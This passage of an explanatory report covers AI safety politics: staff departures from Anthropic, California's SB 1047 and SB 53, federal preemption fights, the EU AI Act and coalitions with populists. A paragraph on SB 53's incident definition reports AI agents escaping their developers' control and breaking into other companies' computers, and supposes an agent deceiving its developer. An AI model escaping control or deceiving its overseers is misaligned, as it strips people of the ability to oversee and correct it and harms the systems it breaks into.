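People in AI safety saw the statement as an attack on an organisation where many of their friends and former colleagues work. A week earlier, *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) had described the underlying dispute between safety advocates who want to persuade developers to stop advancing AI and those who want the most responsible developers to stay in the lead.

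Jacob Coxon brought the dispute to public attention when he resigned from Anthropic that September. Fortune (2026) reported his view that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. He said Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful.

The case for working at Anthropic assumes that somebody will build superintelligence anyway, that the first company to build it will have a large effect on the outcome, that Anthropic would be more careful than the others, and that its participation does not speed up the race so much that the extra care is wasted.

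Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if a careless company wins the AI race and 14% if a careful one does, and the careful company has a one-in-three chance of winning. By competing, it lowers the overall risk by two percentage points. But if its competition also makes every company hurry, and this adds three points no matter who wins, it raises the overall risk by one point. Critics within AI safety have made this argument about Anthropic since well before 2026. Nobody can measure either effect with any confidence, which is one reason people with similar fears reach different conclusions.

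*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon's colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. The two men might have given the same answer to a survey asking how dangerous AI is, but Hubinger stayed at Anthropic.

People move in both directions between the companies and their critics. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he was leaving the largest funder of AI safety to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's model. Someone in that position can influence how a widely used system behaves, which is hard to do from a foundation.

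Benton left Anthropic for the independent evaluator METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argues that competition makes every frontier company spend too little on safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. He also says that Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck. If competition is the main problem, replacing one company's leaders with more conscientious people would not solve it.

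The strongest appeal to leave was Bengio's *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026). Bengio, who had signed the pause letter and the statements on extinction and superintelligence, addressed it to the researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work. He admitted that he had played down the danger for years because he wanted to continue research he loved, and he suspected that they might be doing the same.

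He accepted that insiders have real reasons to stay, above all the information and resources that only they have. But he thought safety teams were not slowing the race enough, partly because their work can conflict with the aim of releasing the next model. He also rejected the claim that America must reach self-improving AI before China, and each company's claim that it must get there first because only it would behave morally. He thought no country or company was ready to build such AI safely.

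Bengio has an interest in the answer. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit to build AI that is safe by design, and he told his readers that it lacked time and people like them. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. His interest doesn't refute his argument, but an Anthropic employee could fairly reply that both men are asking safety researchers to trust one particular organisation.

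In City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, a spokesperson defended Anthropic as having "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". The company pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its responsible scaling policy, which sets out when it should slow down or strengthen its safeguards. The Center for AI Safety's complaint concerns the same policy. According to Constantin, in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promises to pause even if its rivals did not.

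Anthropic's leaders say they would like everyone to slow down together. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'* reported that Amodei and his co-founder Jared Kaplan were among more than 1,000 AI workers who called for an international effort to develop ways of slowing frontier AI. Nearly half of the signatories worked at Anthropic. The signatures may show that staff want a slowdown that no company can achieve alone, or they may let a company ask for restraint while continuing to race. Bengio leans towards the second reading. He recalls that Altman and Amodei gave speeches very like his own at the UN Security Council, but he thinks their actions don't match what they said.

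Companies could help narrow the dispute by publishing any cases in which safety staff delayed or changed important releases, since these would show that their presence is worth something. Employees could also write down in advance what would make them quit, as at least one person at Anthropic reports having done. These conditions would be especially useful if they were public, because outsiders could then see whether employees quit when the conditions were met or found reasons to change them.

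Ethics researchers have had a similar dispute. After her break with Google, Gebru argued for research that doesn't depend on the companies, and many critical scholars have since treated industry employment as a reason to distrust AI safety. Bengio's appeal brings part of the safety community closer to them on this point, but he wants people to leave so they can build advanced AI more safely, while many critical scholars don't want anyone to build it.

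### The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI

Organising a conference or writing a report together takes months, far longer than signing a letter, and forces people to choose whose subjects get space. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, just before a government summit on AI. The speakers included Hinton and Kate Crawford, a leading critical scholar of the industry.

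IASEAI's leadership leans towards safety. Its president, Stuart Russell, founded Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and its first executive director, Mark Nitzberg, holds the same post at the center. Nitzberg also signed the statement against Anthropic. An ethics researcher might therefore see IASEAI as a safety organisation that invites outsiders, though its founders could reply that someone had to start it.

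Roytburg and Miller presented their co-authorship study at IASEAI's second conference, in 2026, and described the association as explicitly positioned where safety, ethics and alignment meet. The conference's proceedings run to more than 650 pages, enough to test that description. Roytburg and Miller found that 9.5% of papers at the established conferences combined safety and ethics. If the share at IASEAI were far higher, the association would be doing more than bringing researchers from the different fields to the same event. Some of the researchers whom Bo and colleagues interviewed doubted that it was doing more than that.

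### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at Britain's 2023 summit commissioned the International AI Safety Report, and Bengio chairs it. It is meant to summarise the science for policymakers without recommending policies, which makes it easier for people who disagree about regulation to take part. The first full edition, in January 2025, had about 100 contributors, with an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD.

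Its contributors came from both sides of the dispute. The writers included the fairness researcher Hoda Heidari, Sayash Kapoor, and Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who has audited facial-recognition systems for bias. The senior advisers included Alondra Nelson and Narayanan, as well as Hinton and Russell. Roel Dobbe, who had joined Raji in criticising the technical definition of safety, was not a contributor and objected to the text.

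The first edition treated bias as a risk in its own right and also covered privacy, market concentration and environmental damage. Few safety texts had covered these subjects at such length. But it listed bias under "malfunctions", with unreliable answers and loss of control. That category suits a hiring program that rejects women by mistake, but is much less suited to a surveillance system that works exactly as a government intended. Raji and Dobbe said that a definition based on accidents would miss this kind of case.

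The second edition, from February 2026, concentrates on "emerging risks" at the frontier of what AI can do. Cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control have their own sections, but bias no longer does. The report still covers jobs and human autonomy, so it is not only about extinction. The editors may have wanted a shorter report, and the United Nations has set up a separate scientific panel on AI with a wider remit. Still, including ethics researchers among the contributors did not secure a lasting place for their subject.

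## Which laws and oversight measures have united or split the camps

Allies find it harder to agree on a bill than on an open letter, because a bill has to specify who must do what, by when and under what penalty. AI safety groups and critics of the technology industry have worked together most easily to protect whistleblowers, make companies report dangerous incidents and stop Congress from overriding state laws. They have had more trouble agreeing on which harms a law should cover and what to concede to get it passed.

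### Agreement without a shared reason

Sunstein used the term "incompletely theorised agreement" to explain how judges and legislators who disagree about basic principles still decide cases and pass laws. Two people can agree to protect an endangered species even if one believes animals have rights and the other hopes the species will yield a medicine. If they had to agree on their reasons first, they might act too late to save it.

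In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Stix and Maas apply the idea to researchers who worry about AI's near-term effects and those who worry about its long-term effects. They recommend it when nobody can resolve a dispute soon and a practical problem can't wait. They suggest using it for subjects such as military AI, disinformation and the publication of research that criminals could misuse. One researcher might want to restrict publication because of fraud against vulnerable people, and another because of what far more advanced systems could do.

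Stix and Maas argue from history that a united field has more influence. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California and set common standards for research on recombinant DNA. Stix and Maas think nanotechnology researchers lost a chance to shape policy because they quarrelled in public in 2003. A few well-chosen cases can't establish this, since an easier problem could explain both a field's unity and its influence.

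Stix and Maas also describe how such agreements fail. People who never discussed their reasons for agreeing don't know when their partners will leave. A quick deal on one policy may end a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy. People may also agree only on words. Everyone can support "responsible AI development", whereas a certification scheme names tests that a company can pass or fail. Stix had first-hand experience of this problem from coordinating the European expert group whose guidelines Metzinger had called ethics washing.

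If they are right, coalitions should form around specific measures that serve several purposes, and weaken when partners must define the harm or trade one measure for another. Partners can also bargain, each supporting a clause that only the other wants. Most of the bills below involve both kinds of cooperation.

### California's two bills

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced SB 1047. An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a version that covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, roughly ten times as many as any existing model had used, at a cost of over $100 million. Developers would have had to assess whether a model could cause mass casualties or $500 million in damage, and could not have released it if the risk was unreasonable. They would also have had to protect whistleblowers and, from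 2028, undergo outside audits.

The bill had three sponsors with different histories. One was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety. Another, Encode Justice, was a youth organisation that began in 2020 with a classic AI ethics cause, opposing a California ballot measure to replace cash bail with risk scores. The third was Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic power. Its director, Teri Olle, gave a reason that a critical scholar could also have given, saying in a California State Senate press release that the state should hold large technology companies accountable for their "outsized influence and unchecked power".

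Nathan Calvin, then at the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, told KQED that people could support SB 1047 without finding stories of murderous machines plausible. The Assembly committee's analysis reproduced texts from different camps: the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, the principles of TechEquity, a group concerned with technology and inequality, the pause letter, and the one-sentence statement on extinction. The California Senate Judiciary Committee recorded support from labour organisations and many technology companies.

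Some of this was bargaining, as SB 1047 would also have created CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, startups and community groups. A public cluster does little to prevent a catastrophe, but it offers something to people who object that a few companies own the machines needed for AI research.

The state Senate first passed the bill 32–1, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, but opposition grew over the summer. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) called the bill fundamentally flawed and asked for a national approach instead. The computer scientist Andrew Ng warned that startups would spend their money on lawyers and auditors to guard against hypothetical risks. Anthropic was lukewarm, and West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024)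 quotes its view that parts of the bill remained "concerning or ambiguous".

Newsom's reasons for the veto included an argument that AI ethics researchers would recognise. In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he asked whether the law should depend on a model's cost and computing power or on a system's actual risks. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) quotes his complaint that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions. A cheap program that wrongly cuts off disability benefits can do more harm than an expensive chatbot that writes poems. But this was an argument for adding a second law, which the bill's industry opponents were not asking for.

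After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics to propose a framework, and Wiener's SB 53 followed in 2025. An early version, which covered only whistleblowers and CalCompute, passed the Senate 37–0. Wiener then added transparency rules, and the Assembly approved the amended bill 45–7, according to the California Legislature. Newsom signed it that September.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) calls SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" in its final analysis. The law requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Developers must report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees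 who assess such risks if they report them.

Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored this bill too, with the Secure AI Project. Unions, civil society organisations, safety groups and Anthropic supported it, and an earlier analysis by the same committee lists TechEquity Action among the supporters. Two trade groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it.

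The coalition was broader than in 2024, but the law required much less of companies. To meet objections, legislators removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, or 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company subject to the full rules. They also removed whistleblower protections for contractors. These concessions may have secured Newsom's signature, but they did not win over the trade groups. Three more still opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further.

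One of the changes later looked especially harmful. Under the amended definition, a loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. An AI agent might escape its developer's control and break into another company's computers, as agents did in 2026. If nobody is hurt and the damage is not catastrophic, the developer might not have to report it, unless the agent also deceived the developer in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe.

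The camps also have CalCompute in common, at least in principle. Its 14-member planning consortium reserves three seats for labour and three for groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates. However, the project depends on funding from the legislature.

### The 99–1 vote

In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into their main budget bill. This kind of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, threatened every camp. It could have blocked rules on deepfakes, biased hiring software and chatbots for children, as well as SB 53, which had not yet passed.

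Amba Kak of AI Now testified against the ban in Congress, and the Future of Life Institute also opposed it. The coalition extended far beyond the AI debate. Justen lists Steve Bannon and the Republicans Marjorie Taylor Greene, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul alongside Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren. Some of them wanted to protect children or workers, some distrusted technology companies, and some objected to the federal government telling states what to do.

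The ban's defeat was less certain than the final vote suggests. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* recounts that Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator, announced a compromise with Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter in the Senate. The newsletter's author responded online that AI safety kept losing every major policy fight. Less than a day later, Blackburn abandoned the deal, saying it would let technology companies exploit children, artists and conservatives. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the ban. Cruz himself voted to remove it once he had lost, so the vote doesn't show that 99 senators wanted states to regulate AI.

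This is the best American example of an incompletely theorised agreement, partly because its members only had to agree to delete some text, without agreeing on which state laws were good. Bannon and Warren could both support the deletion, though they would be very unlikely to draft a discrimination law together.

The coalition survived a second attempt at preemption. When supporters tried to add it to a defence bill that November, more than 290 state lawmakers signed letters against it, and the attempt failed. In December President Trump issued an executive order instead. Justen reports that it set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. The order singled out Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination for criticism. An alliance that defends only the rules its conservative members like would not defend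 that law.

### General-purpose models in Europe

The camps agreed that the EU's AI Act should cover general-purpose models, but then disagreed over which of those models' risks mattered most. The European Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI mainly by its use, such as hiring or border control, and barely addressed models that could serve many such uses.

The Future of Life Institute campaigned for the Act to cover such models. In April 2023 AI Now, researchers from Gebru's institute and others published a brief asking for the same thing. They argued that the developer of a general model should not escape responsibility through a legal disclaimer. A recruitment firm that builds on a biased model, for example, may be unable to inspect the data that made it biased. The Future of Life Institute also worried about the dangers of increasingly capable systems, but both concerns were reasons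 to place duties on the original developer.

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried and failed to replace most of these duties with codes of conduct, partly to protect European companies. The Act, which came into force in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training data. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold, is presumed to carry "systemic risk". Its developer must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

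The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights. A code of practice was supposed to turn the definition into procedures, and Bengio was among the experts who chaired its drafting. Early drafts listed large-scale discrimination among the main risks. The third draft moved it to a list of additional risks that companies could consider, and civil-rights groups objected. The final code of July 2025 singles out four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Companies must still look for other risks, including those to fundamental rights, but have much more discretion over them.

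Safety researchers could argue that discrimination is better handled by the Act's separate rules on high-risk uses such as hiring. That division is reasonable as long as those rules take effect. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, which would mean that the rules addressing safety concerns were in force before those addressing ethics concerns.

### The fight over a federal law

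In July 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House. It requires outside evaluators to check the most advanced models for catastrophic risk and overrides state laws on the same subject. Many safety advocates treated it as the starting point for a better bill. In October Politico published a confidential draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress.

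*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how the draft would work. Trahan set out her own plans for a stronger FRONTIER Act in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026).

| | SB 53 | Anthropic's draft | Trahan's updated FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | None required | Evaluators register with the Commerce Department; the developer may pay them | Evaluators get access from inside the largest companies |
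| Reporting | Critical incidents, within 15 days or 24 hours | Evaluators report imminent risks within 72 hours | Near misses as well as critical incidents |
| Stopping a model | No such power | Commerce must persuade a federal court | Government can order corrections or a pause |

The incident that might escape SB 53, a break-in that injures nobody, is the sort of near miss that Trahan wants companies to report.

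In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), critics from the safety side criticize almost every part of Anthropic's draft bill. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft forbids a developer from making payment depend on the result, but this doesn't solve the problem if the developer can hire a more lenient evaluator the following year.

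To block a model, Commerce would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escaped model. The court would have to consider how blocking the model might harm its developer, users and the public. Calvin, by then Encode's general counsel, said the draft made him "viscerally angry" and pointed out that it did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market.

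Encode and Anthropic had both supported SB 53 a year earlier. They agreed that companies should publish their safety plans, but with a federal law they also had to decide who may stop a model and which state laws to give up in exchange. This is close to what Stix and Maas meant by a brittle agreement.

Anthropic had some grounds for its position, since the Trump administration had already targeted the company. A government that can block a model without going to court could use that power to punish a company it dislikes. Hashim harshly criticizes the draft, but he thinks fear of such treatment explains much of it, and he prefers its provisions on security, containment failures and automated AI research to those in the original FRONTIER Act. A court could guard against political abuse under a fairer standard, such as one that weighs the danger of releasing a model against the harm of delaying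 it.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft bill's wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He said the draft put existing proposals into legislative language and left out some things the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company that circulates a bill is telling Congress what it would accept.

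The dispute was mostly within AI safety, partly because safety groups had the most to lose from the draft. It would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting by frontier developers, but not civil-rights or child-safety laws. The 2025 ban had united the camps because it threatened all their laws. Ethics groups have much less reason to oppose a narrow preemption clause, though they might still object to the precedent.

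The laws at stake had also become stronger. Trahan writes that Illinois has passed the first American law requiring annual independent audits of frontier developers, the measure that California had dropped. A federal law that overrides the Illinois law but allows evaluators to certify themselves would weaken auditing.

The November midterms changed the bargaining. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), written the morning after, Hashim predicted that the new Democratic majorities would pass a stronger bill than the FRONTIER Act early in 2027, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models and narrower preemption. He thought strict liability for developers and limits on data centres might also be possible. If Democrats held 56 Senate seats, they would need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster, and then President Trump's signature. Trahan wants the update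 to address AI that improves itself, which is a safety concern. She adds that voters also want to know who will be responsible if an agent harms them and whether they will keep their jobs.

### Where the organisations stand

The table lists some of the positions that organisations and prominent individuals have taken on particular bills or in public statements. Because it is selective, readers cannot infer anyone's view from their absence from a row.

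| Measure | Supporters | Opponents or doubters |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, Encode, Economic Security California Action, Future of Life Institute | Trade groups; AI Now considers audits insufficient on their own |
| Incident reporting | Encode, Secure AI Project, Economic Security California Action, Anthropic | Chamber of Progress, Silicon Valley Leadership Group |
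| Whistleblower protection | The same four, and the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | The same two, as part of SB 53 |
| Liability for harm | Future of Life Institute, "stochastic parrots" authors | Trade groups, as part of SB 1047 |
| Preemption | Leading the Future (an industry campaign network); Anthropic, for frontier laws | AI Now and Future of Life Institute, for the 2025 ban; Encode, for Anthropic's version |
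| Licensing | Sam Altman in 2023, for powerful models; LawAI's Bullock, for auditors | Narayanan and Kapoor, for models |
| Freely available model weights | Nvidia's chief executive, Hugging Face | Safety researchers who fear that users will remove safeguards |
| Development pause | Future of Life Institute, PauseAI, Torres | Accelerationists |
| Data-centre limits | AI Now, populists on left and right | Technology investors; some safety advocates |

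Whistleblower protection and incident reporting have the broadest support because they produce information that everybody can use. An engineer might reveal that a company hid a model's ability to help make weapons, or that it ignored evidence of bias. SB 53 protects only the first disclosure, since its definition of catastrophic risk does not include discrimination, and so the law favours the safety camp's concerns.

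Audits have a similar problem. AI Now objects that an audit can make a harmful system look acceptable and leave the company in charge of it. An auditor might confirm that software for tracking warehouse workers is equally accurate for men and women, when the workers object to being tracked at all. Safety advocates who want a veto over dangerous models would agree that an audit with no consequences is not enough, though they would veto different systems.

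Licensing and open weights divide people within each camp. Licensing could keep dangerous models off the market but could also keep small developers out. Open weights let outside researchers study a model and give people an alternative to the largest companies. They also let anyone modify the model, and nobody can recall it once it is released. The shutdown requirement in SB 1047 was meant to reduce this conflict by covering only models that the developer directly controls.

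### Populist partners

Data centres have drawn the most people into AI politics. In *The AI Factions*, Gage (2026) counts 41 local ballot measures on data centres in November 2026, and the industry won one. She also distinguishes left-leaning "AI populists" from "MAGA populists", who belong to Trump's movement and distrust large technology companies. The writer Jasmine Sun told Qureshi that the wider opposition to AI includes unions worried about jobs, social conservatives alarmed by AI companions, environmentalists and defenders of states' rights.

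Critical AI fits in easily here. The AI Now Institute's *A roadmap for action* urges people who work on AI to make their concerns relevant to movements for economic populism and against technology oligarchs. The choice is harder for AI safety. Alex McCoy, who organises the left for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that safety advocates can't match the industry's money and need allies with many supporters. He thinks the problems with jobs, surveillance and data centres all stem from a few unaccountable billionaires having too much power. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, fears extinction most but wants to reach people through what already worries them.

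The commentator Anton Leicht objects that a movement that takes up every grievance about AI will end up dropping the risk of extinction. He argues that demands that draw crowds, such as a ban on data centres, don't necessarily make good policy. He also thinks that AI safety's main assets are its expert credibility and the public's general support for regulation, and that a clumsy campaign could lose both.

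Transformer cites a poll in which existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. McCoy could take this as evidence that safety advocates need partners, and Leicht could take it as evidence that those partners will have little reason to keep extinction on the agenda. Sun thinks that broad politics and precise policymaking could coexist, even if some energy goes to the wrong targets. This would require people who march against data centres to also support specific measures, such as a rule on reporting near misses.

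People can support limits on data centres for different reasons. A neighbour wants lower electricity bills, an environmentalist wants less pollution and a safety advocate wants slower AI development. If the company builds in another state instead, the neighbour is satisfied, the environmentalist may not be, and AI development continues. Limits would have a larger effect if many places adopted them together. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity.

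The election results are weaker evidence for a populist strategy than they appear. Gage reports that two AI populist groups campaigned against 11 candidates and all 11 lost, but most were Republicans in a very bad year for their party. In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, while Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside local contests. Both can be true, because a voter who already preferred a Democrat may also dislike data centres.

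Angry language also has drawbacks. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when recordings emerged of him talking about people burning down AI laboratories. He said he regretted the words. In April 2026 police arrested a man over a firebomb attack on Altman's house. The man had posted in PauseAI's public chat, and PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer's article suggests that organised politics can give such anger a peaceful outlet. That is plausible, but a group that invites angry people to join also becomes responsible for what its speakers tell them.

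### Industry money and regulatory capture

AI safety's other source of political strength is Anthropic, which builds frontier models. In February 2026, Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem* reported that the company had given $20 million to Public First Action, the main fundraising operation for pro-safety candidates. By November, according to Gage, Anthropic had given $40 million. The network's winning candidates included Wiener, who will be able to work on these laws in Congress.

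The opponents also have industry money. Leading the Future received $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and another $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. Gage finds that AI ethics groups have influence but spent nothing on elections. A candidate looking for campaign money could therefore hear from two groups of AI investors and employees, and from populists, but not from anyone whose main concern is biased software.

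Safety advocates attacked Anthropic's draft bill despite the company's gifts, which is some evidence of their independence. It would be stronger evidence if Public First supported a candidate who opposed Anthropic on preemption or on the power to block models.

Many critics also suspect that safety laws help the companies they regulate, a problem economists call regulatory capture. Accelerationists suspect that the rules protect large firms from small ones. For example, if compliance costs every developer $5 million a year, a company that earns $500 million would spend 1% of its revenue on compliance, while a startup that earns $10 million would spend half. Altman strengthened this suspicion in May 2023, when he asked the US Senate to create an agency that would license powerful models.

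The California bills are poor examples of laws that favor large AI companies. SB 1047 applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, or $10 million to adapt, and SB 53 reserves its main duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. OpenAI also opposed SB 1047. The safety-side commentary *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211* challenged critics to withdraw the claim that the bill would give OpenAI and other large companies a permanent monopoly. OpenAI's opposition suggests that it didn't expect to benefit from the bill, but it doesn't entirely refute the critics, because a company may oppose a law that hurts it even if the law hurts its rivals more.

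Critical scholars worry more that companies will win weak laws and gain influence. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* says that companies spent 2023 claiming to favour regulation and then changed course. The AI Now Institute (2025) calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", since a technology that is supposed to solve everything takes priority over every other goal. A legislator who believes that AGI will soon cure diseases may hesitate to slow it down to protect workers' privacy. Safety advocates would answer that the same belief is a reason to stop a company from building AGI carelessly.

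These two versions of the objection imply different laws. If large companies use safety to keep rivals out, their lobbying should produce strict rules that only they can afford, but if they use it to avoid control, the rules should weaken as a bill advances. The changes to SB 53 fit the second pattern much better. Legislators removed audits, reduced penalties and kept companies' assessments of the models they use internally out of public view, all of which helped the largest developers. They also raised the revenue threshold for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million, which spared smaller companies rather than shutting them out.
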